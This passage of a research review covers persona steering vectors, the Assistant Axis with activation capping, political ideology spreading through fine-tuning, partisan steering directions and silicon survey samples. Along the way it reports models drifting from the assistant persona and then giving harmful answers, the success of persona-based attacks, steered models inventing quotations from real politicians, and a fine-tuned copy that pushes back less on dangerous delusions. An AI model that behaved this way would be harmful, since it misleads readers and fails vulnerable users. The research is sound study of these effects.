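The usual recipe compares text that shows a trait with text that does not. Let $\bar h^{+}$ be the average activations at one layer while the model writes with the trait, and $\bar h^{-}$ the average without it. Then

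$$v=\bar h^{+}-\bar h^{-},\qquad h\leftarrow h+\alpha v$$

Suppose the list has only three numbers, averaging (2, 5, 1) with the trait and (2, 1, 3) without it. Then $v$ is (0, 4, −2). With α at 0.5, the program adds (0, 2, −1) to the activations of every token as the model writes, and the later layers compute from the altered numbers. A negative α pushes the text away from the trait. Averaging over many questions cancels the subject matter and leaves mainly what differs between the two conditions.

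*Persona Vectors*, by Runjin Chen and colleagues (2025), automated this recipe so that it needs only a description of a trait in plain words. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, set out the steps:

1. From the description, the program generates five instructions that call for the trait, five that call for its opposite, and 40 questions. Half of the questions serve to build the vector and half to test it.
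2. The model answers each of the 20 building questions under each instruction ten times, which gives 1,000 replies meant to show the trait and 1,000 meant to show the opposite.
3. A judge model scores every reply for the trait and for coherence, and the program discards replies that fail on either.
4. The program averages the activations over the remaining replies in each group and subtracts one average from the other.

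Chen and colleagues found the best layer by trying every fourth one. For most traits it was layer 20 in Qwen2.5-7B and layer 16 in Llama 3.1 8B. They focused on three undesirable traits (malice, sycophancy and the invention of facts) and found that steering towards a trait generally worked better than steering away from it. Scores on general tests fell as the steering grew stronger.

That cost motivated a less obvious use of the vectors, called preventive steering. Suppose a developer has to fine-tune a model on data that would also teach it to flatter. She adds the sycophancy vector during training. Because the vector already produces the flattery, training does less to build it into the weights. She removes the vector after training, and ideally the model then doesn't flatter.

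Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested this on three models in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, using training data that displayed sycophancy or invented facts. Without preventive steering, training raised the trait to between 89% and 100%. Strong preventive steering held sycophancy to 28% in Llama 3.1 8B, but only to 60% and 76% in the two Qwen models. It reduced invented facts much less, leaving them at 70% or above in all three models.

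Coherence and general knowledge barely changed in these tests, but the models' readiness to refuse harmful requests changed more. Preventive steering against invented facts unintentionally cut the success rate of one set of attacks on the smaller Qwen model from 72% to 4%. Tang and colleagues suspect that the training data had made the model less likely to refuse and that the vector mostly counteracted this. With preventive steering against sycophancy in Llama, attacks became slightly more successful. Each figure comes from a single run, so the small shifts may be noise.

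In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) found usable persona vectors within the first 0.22% of Olmo 3's pretraining. They extracted vectors from 17 saved stages by describing a character and letting the model continue the story, since a base model continues text better than it follows instructions. The early vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated), yet they still steered the post-trained model. This fits the view that post-training selects a character the model has already learned. Some traits emerged much later than others. The malice vector was at full strength after about 12 billion tokens, while humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining.

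Researchers can use the same tools to look for a political stance in a model and to audit what training has encouraged in it, as in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026).

### The default assistant as a direction

Lu and colleagues applied a similar method to whole characters. They had three models, with 27 to 70 billion weights, play 275 roles such as editor, jester and oracle. In each role, the models answered 240 questions under five different system prompts. The researchers averaged the activations for each role and looked for the direction along which the roles differed most. In every model, this direction ran from bards, ghosts and tricksters at one end to consultants and reviewers at the other, and the default assistant was almost at the consultants' end. They then subtracted the average of all roles from the default assistant's average and called the resulting direction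 the Assistant Axis.

Steering a model away from the assistant end made it adopt other identities more readily. When a Qwen model was told that it was an economist and asked where it came from, it named the laboratory that built it. With moderate steering, it answered that it was born in São Paulo. With very strong steering, Llama and Gemma produced mystical, theatrical prose whatever role they were given.

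Models also drift along this axis without any steering. Coding help kept them near the assistant end, but conversations with emotionally vulnerable users, conversations about the model's own nature, and requests to write in a particular authorial voice moved them away. The further a model had moved, the more often it answered a harmful question in the next turn, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Harmfulness also depended heavily on the role, since the demon was more harmful than the angel even though both are about equally far from the assistant.

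To hold a model in place, Lu and colleagues use activation capping:

$$h\leftarrow h-v\cdot\min(\langle h,v\rangle-\tau,\,0)$$

Here $v$ is the axis, scaled to length 1, and $\langle h,v\rangle$ measures how far the current activations lie towards the assistant end. If the floor τ is 5, the program does nothing when the measurement is 7, but adds $2v$ when it is 3 to bring it up to 5. Ordinary steering always changes the activations, whereas a cap changes them only when the measurement falls below τ. With τ near the assistant's typical value, and with caps on 8 layers in Qwen and 16 in Llama, harmful replies to persona-based attacks fell by nearly 60% with no loss on four tests of ability. Lu and colleagues used the same tests to pick the best of many settings, so the figure probably overstates the benefit a little.

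A floor measured in English does not suit other languages. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, extracted the axis from a Qwen model in 31 languages. Cosine similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.911 for Spanish down to 0.378 for Swahili, while two separate English extractions had a similarity of 0.969. Languages with less text on the web tended to have less similar axes. Chinese was an exception, with a similarity of 0.62 even though Chinese text is plentiful on the web and Qwen's developer is Chinese. In all 30 other languages, the assistant's ordinary replies fell below the English floor, so an English cap would alter replies that had not drifted.

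The practical effect looks smaller than the geometry suggests. When Yoo and colleagues pushed the model away from its assistant persona, using a language's own axis instead of the English one raised the rate of harmful help by only 2.1 percentage points. They used machine translations that no human had checked, which may account for some of the differences.

### What strong steering does to the text

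Every steering method degrades the text if applied too strongly. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, found that a strongly steered Qwen model repeated itself across trials, used grandiose language and occasionally switched between English and Chinese. They mostly kept the steering strength, α, at 3 or below. Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, got gibberish from Llama 3.3 70B when α exceeded 0.4. These values aren't comparable because α multiplies vectors of different lengths in the two papers. Moskvoretskii and colleagues avoid this problem by expressing strength as a fraction of the typical size of the model's activations.

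Standard tests can fail to detect that steering has made a model's prose incoherent. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) steered two small models towards six personas and scored the coherence of their replies. Coherence fell soonest when they steered towards an extreme persona. But scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, changed by no more than 0.5% for five of the six personas, even at steering strengths that made the prose incoherent.

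Izawa and colleagues argue that the usual method, steering the activations between layers, also amplifies things unrelated to the persona, because those activations carry everything the model has computed so far. They traced the personas to three attention heads in a single layer of each model. Attention heads are the components that bring in information from earlier tokens. Switching off the important heads removed much of the persona but left coherence and general knowledge intact. When they steered only the three heads in Qwen2.5-7B towards humour, the average humour score within the coherent range was 60.7 out of 100, compared with 17.8 for the usual method. Steering the heads gave the best result in 20 of 24 comparisons. In two larger models, though, such heads were spread over several layers, so the single-layer finding may not hold at scale.

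Steering can also be too weak to change a model's writing much. Frising and Balcells derived directions for the Big Five personality traits from Llama's descriptions of 406 fictional characters. Steering towards extraversion reliably changed which statements the model chose to describe itself, but it had little influence on open-ended writing, and other information in the prompt could easily override it.

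A model's decisions may not change even when its wording does. Sun and Zhang had Qwen2.5-7B play economic games in which it could share up to $100. In the simplest game, an altruism vector raised the average gift from $15 to $55. In a game where the model had to make amends for a loss it had caused, a judge's altruism ratings tripled, but the payment rose by only 50%.

Steering toward forgiveness gave worse results. In a game about trusting a partner who had cheated before, the steered model talked at length about rebuilding confidence, and the judge rated this as highly forgiving. But the model sent the partner small, cautious sums of around $30, and its choices became less forgiving as the steering got stronger. The unsteered model had more often sympathised with the partner and taken the risk. These results come from a single small model in one-off games, but they are a serious warning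 for anyone who evaluates a persona by reading its replies, as most of the studies here do with a judge model.

### Prompting, fine-tuning and steering compared

Prompting is hard to beat. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared it with steering on personality, sentiment and language features, at three levels of detail that might run from enthusiasm to celebratory emphasis to the word "hooray". They combined scores for hitting the target, following the question and fluency into one score out of 4. On Gemma 2 9B, prompting scored about 3.1 overall, compared with 2.56 for the best steering method, which learns its vector by training, and 1.98 for difference-of-means steering.

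Steering falls behind prompting mostly on fine detail. For broad personality traits such as enthusiasm, difference-of-means steering scored 3.10, as good as prompting. For exact wording, such as making the model say "hooray", it averaged 0.07 over all three domains, while prompting stayed around 3.

Heyman and Vandeputte suggest that ordinary steering produces weaker traits than prompting because it changes the model's activations by the same amount at every token. They measured the change a prompt makes and found that it was large at some tokens and close to zero at others. They then ran the persona vectors of Chen and colleagues at the strength that made the text as coherent as prompted text. The vectors reached average trait scores of 29, 30 and 35 out of 100 on three models, while prompting reached 92, 96 and 72. A steering method trained to imitate the uneven pattern of a prompt at every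 layer scored 93, 96 and 84.

That appears to favor steering slightly, but the comparison depends on which side effects are counted. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models and measured knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and safety as well as prose quality. The prompt-imitating method expressed the target concepts more strongly than prompting did, but it did more damage on other measures. No steering method did better than prompting without larger side effects. The target concepts were of many kinds, few of them personas, and the models date from 2024.

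The numbers in this table are Yang and colleagues' results for the smaller model, on scales from 0 to 2. The rows without numbers describe the methods in general.

| | Prompt | Fine-tuning with LoRA | Difference-of-means steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in the target | 0.96 | 1.08 | 0.31 |
| Loss of relevance to the question | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Loss of fluency | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.26 |
| Preparation | Write a description | Collect examples and train | Collect contrasting replies and average |
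| Cost in use | Extra text to process each time | Almost none | One addition per token |
| Access needed | Ordinary use | The weights | The activations |
| How to undo it | Delete the text | Remove the adapter | Set α to 0 |
| What a user could read | The prompt, if the company shows it | Nothing | Nothing |

LoRA's loss of relevance seems at odds with the coherence that Maiya and colleagues found in their trained characters, but the training differed a great deal. Yang and colleagues used 72 pairs of replies for each concept, while Maiya and colleagues trained each character on thousands of texts, many of them about the character itself. Difference-of-means steering needs fewer examples than LoRA to reach most of its full effect, but that effect is small.

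Fine-tuning makes most sense for a persona that has to last, even when users try to make the model drop it. It is a poor choice for a service that switches between many personas, as *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (2026) points out. Prompts suit that service better, though they may fail when the persona is far from the model's default behavior. A LoRA adapter is easy to remove while it is a separate file, but once a developer merges it into the weights, undoing the change requires the original model.

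A developer can adjust a steering vector's strength by degrees, a practical advantage that the table doesn't show. They can also make the effect of steering more permanent by training it into the weights. *VSPO* (2026) does this by using steering to produce varied behaviour during reinforcement training.

Prompting and steering also work together. Heyman and Vandeputte tested instructions about format, such as writing in a set number of sections. On Gemma 2 2B, accuracy was 67% with a prompt alone and 83% with a prompt and one of their single-layer steering methods, but coherence fell from 88.6 to 84.5.

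## Confining a model to a school of thought

A model can describe a doctrine as an encyclopedia would, argue for it when asked to, or answer every question from inside it without naming it. If a man asks about his dream of falling, a model describing psychoanalysis would explain what Freud thought about such dreams, one arguing for psychoanalysis would give reasons to think Freud was right, and one confined to psychoanalysis would simply answer that he has buried a wish.

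Ordinary assistants do the first two on request. Confinement is harder to define, because no doctrine covers every question. Psychoanalysis has no position on road tolls, for example, but a model confined to it still has to respond when asked about them. Most of the research concerns politics and economics, and it suggests that models tend to fill such gaps with opinions usually associated with the doctrine.

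*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) tells models to respond as a voter, a legislator or a justice, then places them on the scales that political scientists use for people. It treats the results as "role-conditioned ideological patterns" rather than as commitments. A model that reasons like a conservative justice when told to respond as one may not lean conservative when asked for help with a budget.

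Early projects deliberately trained models to lean toward a group's views. *OpinionGPT* (Haller, Aynetdinov and Akbik, 2023) trained LoRA adapters for Llama 2, one for each of 11 groups such as liberals, Germans and teenagers. The training text came from Reddit forums where only members of the group are supposed to answer. Visitors to a website could put one question to several adapters and compare the replies. When asked about stricter gun laws, the liberal adapter gave a reply supporting a national registry, while the conservative adapter's reply supported more guns. The women's adapter answered as an Australian because it had learned other traits of the women who post on Reddit besides their sex.

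In *PoliTune*, Agiza, Mostagir and Reda (2024) trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B to lean left or right. They started with posts from Truth Social, a platform popular with conservatives, and from left-leaning Reddit forums. The raw posts were too messy to train on, so a larger model turned them into pairs of opposed answers for direct preference optimisation. In one right-leaning pair, the preferred answer to a question about checking sources relies on the Heritage Foundation, the Cato Institute and Fox News, so the training also covers what counts as evidence. Reda explains in Brown University's *Researchers show how AI tools can be tuned* that the team wanted to know whether about a day's work on a laptop could override a developer's expensive work on a model's behaviour.

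### Two hundred answers about economics

Both of those projects gave a model political opinions on purpose. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, studied the effect of narrow, respectable training data. They wrote 200 technical questions about economics, such as what determines the best tax base. Claude Opus 4 answered each one three times: in the manner of free-market economists such as Milton Friedman, in the manner of economists who stress market failure, such as Joseph Stiglitz, and in a balanced way. It was instructed not to mention parties, politicians or culture-war topics. The right-leaning answer on the tax base includes a warning that taxes on capital discourage investment, while the left-leaning one includes the point that capital income goes mostly to the rich. Both answers are defensible, and every dataset passed OpenAI's training-data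 screening.

The researchers fine-tuned a copy of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on each set of answers and then asked about other subjects. A judge model scored every reply from 0 (right-leaning) to 1 (left-leaning). Each model answered every prompt several times, and the shift compares the average scores:

$$\Delta_{\text{tuned}}=\bar s_{\text{tuned}}-\bar s_{\text{original}}$$

Here "original" means GPT-4.1 before this training. If it averages 0.65 on criminal justice and the fine-tuned copy averages 0.33, the shift is −0.32. *Breadth* is the range of categories outside the training data where the average shift reliably differs from zero.

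By that measure, the right-leaning and left-leaning copies each moved in the expected direction in all ten ideological categories, including the environment, health, education and cultural taste. They also moved on everyday matters such as shopping and food, but replies to 46 questions about hobbies, games and practical skills barely changed.

Musical taste had a similar effect. The researchers trained two more copies on 100 short answers about music, one preferring country and the other preferring pop, indie and hip-hop. The country copy moved at least as far right as the one trained on free-market economics. But its training answers also included moral views, such as a recommendation of songs for children with "lyrics that aren't filthy".

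The table shows the average shift over the ten categories, where negative means rightward. It also shows scores on two sets of 85 prompts designed to draw out extreme views, from 0 (no extreme content) to 1 (fully extreme).

| Training data | Average shift | Extremity, right-wing prompts | Extremity, left-wing prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (GPT-4.1) | 0 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Right-leaning economics | −0.20 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
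| Balanced economics | −0.05 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Left-leaning economics | +0.20 | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| Country music | −0.22 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Pop, indie and hip-hop | +0.15 | 0.28 | 0.40 |

Data that a business might use also had an effect. Fifty answers to personnel policy questions, written in the voice of a consultant concerned with diversity, produced about 90% of the shift caused by the left-leaning economics text. Text not written by a model had an effect too. Copies trained on question-and-answer pages from right-leaning and left-leaning think tanks shifted by −0.07 and +0.11 respectively, although those pages were openly political.

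### Whether fine-tuning adds anything to a prompt

A developer might hope to see all this coming by trying out the examples in a prompt. Graham and colleagues therefore gave the original GPT-4.1 five training examples and told it to keep the same style, perspective and values on all topics. They call the difference between the two shifts *amplification*:

$$\bar\Delta_{\text{tuned}}-\bar\Delta_{\text{prompted}}$$

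where each term is a model's average shift over the prompts in one category. On economics itself, prompting recovered most of the effect: −0.21 against −0.26 for the right-leaning answers, and +0.17 against +0.24 for the left-leaning ones.

On other subjects, five left-leaning examples in the prompt moved the model by about 0.15 on average, close to the 0.20 from fine-tuning. Five right-leaning examples moved it by only −0.01, compared with −0.20 from fine-tuning. The paper concludes that prompting is an easy way to preview the direction in which fine-tuning will move a model. That holds for the left-leaning data, but the preview would have been nearly useless for the right-leaning data. On criminal justice, the right-leaning examples moved the model slightly left. GPT-4.1 leans left by default, so five examples may be too few to overcome this.

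The most important control, training on balanced answers, also moved GPT-4.1 slightly rightward in all ten categories. On the Political Compass, a public questionnaire with 62 propositions, GPT-4.1 began at −8.4 on an economic scale where negative means left. Training on balanced economics moved it to −3.5, and training on right-leaning economics moved it to −4.0. Some of the rightward movement therefore comes from training on economics of any kind, or from weakening the model's original left lean.

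A replication on Gemma 3 12B, a smaller model from Google, had similar results. Left-leaning economics shifted the model by +0.09 and right-leaning economics by −0.04, but balanced economics shifted it by −0.06. On average, the free-market answers had no effect beyond that of the balanced answers.

Mixing in neutral data reduces the shifts, though unevenly. Adding 200 ordinary assistant replies to each set of 200 economics answers halved the leftward shift in GPT-4.1, but it remained reliable in all ten categories. The rightward shift fell to −0.02 and remained reliable in only two categories.

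### Whether judges and leading prompts exaggerate the effect

A model from the same family as the one under test scored the replies, so the scores could be biased. Three other judges, two of them from other companies, gave shifts that correlated with the original ones at 0.98 or better. The size of the shifts varied somewhat by judge, with the right-leaning copy's average ranging from −0.14 to −0.21 and the left-leaning copy's from +0.15 to +0.24.

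Graham and colleagues also ran tests without a judge. In one, the model picked between a right-leaning and a left-leaning answer to 159 questions. GPT-4.1 chose the left-leaning answer 70% of the time, compared with 42% for the right-leaning copy, 59% for the balanced copy and 86% for the left-leaning copy. An earlier version of this test had always listed the right-leaning option first, and fine-tuning had made the right-leaning copy more likely to pick whichever option came first. Averaging over both orders reduced that copy's shift from −0.38 to −0.27, so the order had inflated the first result but did not account for all of it. The country-music copy shifted most on questionnaires written by people. On a German voting-advice test, its agreement with the AfD, the party furthest to the right in the Bundestag, was 89%, compared with 24% for GPT-4.1.

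The broad shift in opinion is therefore real, but the extremity scores deserve more suspicion. Under the judge's instructions, a reply earned the best score by pushing back against the prompt and explaining why it was harmful. A neutral reply, or a refusal without an explanation, scored 0.4 to 0.6 on the extremity scale. A model that has learned to write dry academic prose can therefore score as more extreme just because it stops objecting.

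The scores are consistent with this. The right-leaning copy scored higher on the left-wing prompts than on the right-wing ones, and the balanced copy tied with it on the right-wing prompts. In a rerun of the right-wing set with more replies per prompt, the scores were 0.14 for GPT-4.1, 0.29 for the balanced copy and 0.40 for the right-leaning copy. The balanced copy's increase over GPT-4.1 was thus more than half as large as the right-leaning copy's.

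Some of the replies are clearly extreme, though. When asked about a book on race and intelligence, a copy trained on a conversational version of the right-leaning answers attributed most of the gap in IQ scores between Black and white people to genes. When asked for its opinion of landlords, the pop and hip-hop copy called those who live off inherited property "mostly a parasite". The left-leaning economics copy argued that redistribution usually needs violence or the threat of it, but it was responding to a request for the best case for violent revolution, so its reply is better evidence that it will argue for a doctrine than that it is confined to one.

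Leading questions can slant a model's answers without any fine-tuning. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on ten contested topics in the United States, Britain and Australia. Some questions differed only in loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants", while others were built on opposing premises. Both changes moved the models toward the side the wording suggested, by an average of 0.74 points for terms and 1.14 for premises on a five-point scale. Changing the terms reversed which side the model took in 16.9% of pairs for the seven models with public weights, and in 4.2% for the three closed ones.

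The researchers call this ideological mimicry, and it was also strong when the prompt included the user's beliefs. The average answer from Claude Haiku 5.5 differed by 0.61 points between a user described as liberal and one described as conservative, and the average answer from Qwen 3.6 27B differed by 1.48. Race, sex, age and education made little difference. A user can evidently move a model's answers some way toward a school of thought just by talking like a member.

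Mimicry cannot explain the main result about economics, because GPT-4.1 and its fine-tuned copies answered the same questions. But it could explain part of the extremity scores. Fine-tuning may make a model more likely to follow a leading prompt, whatever doctrine it has learned, and such a prompt would then produce more extreme answers from the fine-tuned copy than from the original. The ordinary questions and the forced choices are better evidence that the doctrine itself has spread.

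### Why a doctrine brings other opinions with it

Nothing in free-market economics implies a view on prison sentences. But the people who write free-market economics often have one, and a language model learns from what people write. Kang and colleagues' formula, in which a model continues a text as if it had picked a plausible speaker, shows how the view could come along. Suppose that half of the speakers a model might pick are free-marketeers, and that 60% of those favour longer sentences, compared with 30% of everyone else. (These numbers are invented.) The chance of an answer in favour of longer sentences is then

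$$0.5\times0.6+0.5\times0.3=0.45$$

If fine-tuning makes every speaker a free-marketeer, the chance rises to 0.60, although no training example mentioned prison.

By the same arithmetic, an inference about the speaker can't take the model past 60%, the share among free-marketeers. Such an inference therefore explains a moderate shift across many topics better than it explains claims that few economists of any kind would make. Those claims probably also have another cause, such as the model losing its resistance to leading prompts.

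Other experiments show that training a model on harmless details can make it write like the kind of speaker those details suggest. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained a model to give nineteenth-century names for birds. According to Terry's *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026), the model then acted in general as if it came from the nineteenth century. Someone who routinely uses old bird names probably lived long ago, even though the names themselves don't imply anything about the rest of the world.

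*Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) tests the inference more directly. For each of six beliefs, the researchers trained ten models on the immediate reactions a believer might have to everyday situations. Words naming the belief appeared in at most 1.2% of the training replies, yet the models moved 19 to 32 points toward the belief when asked about it in general terms. The training also changed how they explained events and what they noticed and remembered.

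Tone can be enough to identify the speaker. Graham and colleagues had a model rewrite accurate answers about food safety in the voice of a wellness magazine. GPT-4.1 trained on the rewritten answers became more credulous about medicine, history and religion. Part of that change is the voice carrying over, since the judge scored the style of reasoning, and even scores for replies about hobbies shifted by 0.27. But the model became worse at correcting users who described dangerous delusions. Its score for pushing back fell from 0.74 to 0.58, while a copy trained on the plain version of the answers scored 0.82.

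The inferred speaker need not fit a party. A copy trained on the opinions of a snobbish lover of classical music moved right on personal relationships and slightly left on the environment, a mix more typical of a certain kind of professor than of a politician. Graham and colleagues say the cause of the spread is still an open question. Some of it may be word association rather than belief, since their right-leaning copies were also more likely to turn right at a fork in the road and to prefer starboard to port.

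Training a model on preferences associated with a political leaning does not always give it that leaning. Terry trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B on about a hundred one-line answers naming favourite sports teams from coastal states, and another on about a hundred naming teams from the American South. He expected the coastal copy to become more liberal and the Southern copy more conservative. Both copies' political answers changed, sometimes drastically, but in similar ways and in no clear partisan direction. When asked to explain a rating on abortion, the coastal copy replied, "Shafts of anxiety drive taco ingredient selection". Terry suggests that the models had learned to voice opinions, which the original avoided, or had become less coherent.

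His result shows why a change from the original model is weak evidence that a doctrine is spreading. If it is, opposite training sets should move the model in opposite directions. The economics and country-versus-pop pairs do this in GPT-4.1, but Terry's teams do not, perhaps because a team's name reveals much less about a speaker than a paragraph of argument does.

Some evidence links this spread across topics to a small set of neurons. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned left-leaning and right-leaning versions of four small models on each of six political topics, then compared the activity of individual neurons. About 4.35% of neurons differed between the two versions whatever the topic, and 0.65% differed only for particular topics. When the researchers copied the activity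 of the shared neurons from a right-leaning version into the original model, its answers moved right on every topic. Copying the activity of the topic-specific neurons mostly affected answers on their own topic.

Freezing the shared neurons during fine-tuning reduced the spread to other topics by 20% on average without weakening the intended effect. Most of the spread remained, so these neurons account for at most part of it.

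The format of the training data also limits what fine-tuning changes. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on survey answers about one topic improved a model's match with human answers on nearly all the others. But the model had learned only to choose option letters, and its free-form replies showed no visible change. Evidently, a model can adopt a set of opinions when answering a questionnaire without expressing them in free-form writing.

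### A partisan direction and what it does to the text

Steering can impose a political side without retraining. Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, used 190,491 tweets by sitting members of the US Congress to look for the direction in Llama 3.1 8B's activations that represents party. When asked which party a tweet's author belonged to, the model answered correctly 64.4% of the time. Its activations contained much more information about party than its answers did. Tam trained a simple classifier on the activations at each of the model's 32 layers, and the one at layer 18 separated the parties with an AUC of 0.945. This means it would rank a random Republican tweet as more Republican than a random Democratic one 94.5% of the time.

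A steering vector is usually made by subtracting one group's average activations from the other's, but this method reached only 0.715 at the same layer. Partisanship in this model evidently involves more than the difference between two averages. Tam chose layer 18 because the direction was stable by then and enough layers remained for a change to affect the text.

She steered the model both ways on 150 prompts about contested issues, with changes of 15% to 30% of the size of the activations. Three patterns recurred:

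- **Reversed stance.** Steered left, the model continued "Medicare for All would" with the promise of comprehensive insurance for every American. Steered right, it predicted "a nightmare for taxpayers".
- **Changed register.** Bernie Sanders was "a champion of the working class" in one direction and "the radical left" in the other. Both continuations about repealing Obamacare opposed repeal, but the leftward one quoted a Democratic senator and the rightward one relied on medical charities.
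- **Invented quotations.** The "nightmare" remark came with the name of Mo Brooks, a Republican congressman, and an estimate of the tax increase. Tam could not trace such statements to anything the people named had said.

The invented quotations are the most troubling of these, because the people are real and usually belong to the matching political camp, so a reader has little reason to doubt them. Steering may not be what makes the model invent quotations, though, and seems mainly to influence whose names it uses. With the partisan direction removed, the model still made up a byline for the law professor Jonathan Turley, with a date and time. Small models often continue a fragment like "Packing the Supreme Court would be" as if it opened a news article, and news articles have bylines and quotations.

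Tam writes that steering reliably flips the model's stance, but among her published examples, only the continuations about Medicare for All and the minimum wage clearly reverse. When steered left on enlarging the Supreme Court, the model generated text in which Barack Obama warns against the idea. She doesn't report how often each pattern occurred, and she tested only one small model.

The direction also changed the model's answers to some questions that mention no policy. When asked where in the United States to move, the model recommended Austin, Portland, Denver and Seattle when steered left, and Oklahoma City, Omaha, Des Moines, Kansas City and Tulsa when steered right. Its advice on cars and home energy showed no partisan difference. This fits the idea that steering toward a doctrine also brings in whatever the training text associates with it. Cities have political reputations, and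 Tam's direction came entirely from politicians' tweets.

If one direction carried all of the model's partisanship, removing it should leave neutral text. To remove it, a program subtracts the part of the activations $h$ that lies along the direction $\hat\omega$, scaled to length 1:

$$h\leftarrow h-\langle h,\hat\omega\rangle\,\hat\omega$$

Removing the component along a direction of (1, 0) from activations of (3, 4) leaves (0, 4). This worked for Bernie Sanders, about whom the model wrote a bland note describing a senator from Vermont. But the model now continued "Medicare for All would" with "a step back for patient care and physician autonomy", a conservative argument, while its continuation about repealing Obamacare leaned left.

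Tam gives three possible reasons, and more than one may be true. The model may have learned a general lean from its training text or from the preferences of the people who rated its replies, and that lean may be spread through all its weights rather than concentrated in one direction. Partisanship may occupy several directions, and the classifier may have found only the strongest. Or later layers may rebuild the signal from other information that still contains it.

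The first reason fits the outputs that still lean left but not the conservative one about Medicare, which suggests that the remaining lean depends on the topic. A simpler difficulty is that the activations also have to encode how such a sentence usually continues, and most people who write "Medicare for All would" have already taken a side. Subtracting one direction at layer 18 does not determine which side the continuation will favor. Whether any continuation could count as neutral is a separate question.

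## Making a model speak for a subpopulation

Members of a subpopulation, such as pensioners or Kenyans, disagree with each other, so a model that speaks for them has to give many answers that vary roughly as theirs do. A school of thought is different, because a single answer can be recognisably Freudian. Most of the evidence on whether models can reproduce the variation within a group comes from opinion surveys, because they record how large samples of real people answered the same questions.

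### What a good simulation has to match

Suppose a town has equal numbers of young and old residents and asks them whether to close the high street to cars. Sixty percent of the young and 40% of the old say yes. A simulation of the town can be right or wrong about the overall average, the spread of opinion within each group, the differences between the groups, and individual residents' answers.

All four invented models in this table get the overall average right, at 50%. Spread is the standard deviation within a group, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. The last column shows the share of residents whose answer the model would match on average.

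| | Young: yes | Old: yes | Spread within groups | Residents matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real residents | 60% | 40% | 0.49 | |
| Model that ignores age | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 50% |
| Model that exaggerates age | 100% | 0% | 0 | 60% |
| Model that swaps the groups | 40% | 60% | 0.49 | 48% |
| Model with the right shares | 60% | 40% | 0.49 | 52% |

The model that exaggerates age gives everyone in the same age group the same answer, yet it matches more residents than any other model. Someone who knows only a person's age does best by always guessing the most common answer for that age, which removes all variation within the group. A model can therefore predict individuals well and still produce a very unrealistic population. The model with the right shares matches only 52% of residents because age is a weak predictor of a particular person's opinion.

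da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026), in *Population Fidelity*, use a similar example with three groups to separate the amount of difference between groups from its pattern. The model that swaps the groups has the right amount of difference but gives each group the other's opinions.

### Silicon samples

The idea of replacing survey respondents with a language model goes back to Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*. They called the simulated respondents a "silicon sample". They also introduced the term "algorithmic fidelity" for how accurately the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social backgrounds in a model mirror those in human subpopulations. A model with enough of it should meet four criteria:

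- People cannot tell its answers from human ones.
- People can work out the respondent's background from the answers.
- The answers follow naturally from the background that the prompt supplies.
- Attitudes, behaviour and demographics are related to each other as they are in human data.

Argyle and colleagues tested GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. For every participant in an American survey, they wrote a short first-person backstory saying, for instance, that the speaker was conservative, a strong Republican, white, male and young. The backstory ended with an unfinished sentence such as "In 2016, I voted for", and they recorded how likely GPT-3 was to continue it with each candidate's name.

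Taking the backstories from a survey corrects for the fact that people who write on the web are not a representative sample. If $V$ is a vote and $b$ a backstory, then

$$P(V)=\sum_b P(V\mid b)\,P(b)$$

The model is used to estimate how people with a given backstory vote, and the survey provides the share of people with each backstory. Suppose the model gives a rural voter an 80% chance of voting Republican and an urban voter 30%. If urban people wrote 90% of the training text, the model's overall figure without any backstory might be about 35%. In a country where 70% of voters are urban, weighting the two estimates by the actual population shares gives 45%.

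The correction disappears if the model also invents the people. In *The Personality Trap*, Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) gave five models 826 completed personality questionnaires and asked for a description of each respondent. GPT-4o described 99% of them as white and about 0.1% as conservative. When the researchers changed the questionnaires to maximise a trait called psychoticism, the share of non-binary people in GPT-4o's descriptions rose from 29% to 89%.

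GPT-3 did well on Argyle and colleagues' tests. In one, it listed four words to describe Republicans or Democrats, as human participants had done. Judges thought humans had written 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's. They guessed the writer's party correctly for 60.1% of the human lists and 52.8% of GPT-3's (chance would be 33%). In the voting test, GPT-3 predicted the Republican vote share among survey participants to within six percentage points for each of three presidential elections, and its predictions matched individual participants' reported votes 85% to 89% of the time.

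The voting test was fairly easy, though, because the backstories included party and ideology. Agreement was 97% for strong partisans but only 53% to 62% for independents, whose backstories contained less information about how they would vote. A harder test used eleven of a participant's survey answers to predict the twelfth. The associations between answers were about as strong in GPT-3's data as in the human data, differing by an average of 0.026 on a scale from 0 to 1.

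Argyle and colleagues saw silicon samples mainly as a cheap way to try out questions and hypotheses before a study with people, and their four-word study cost $29. They did not claim that GPT-3 could simulate a particular person.

### When demographics explain too much

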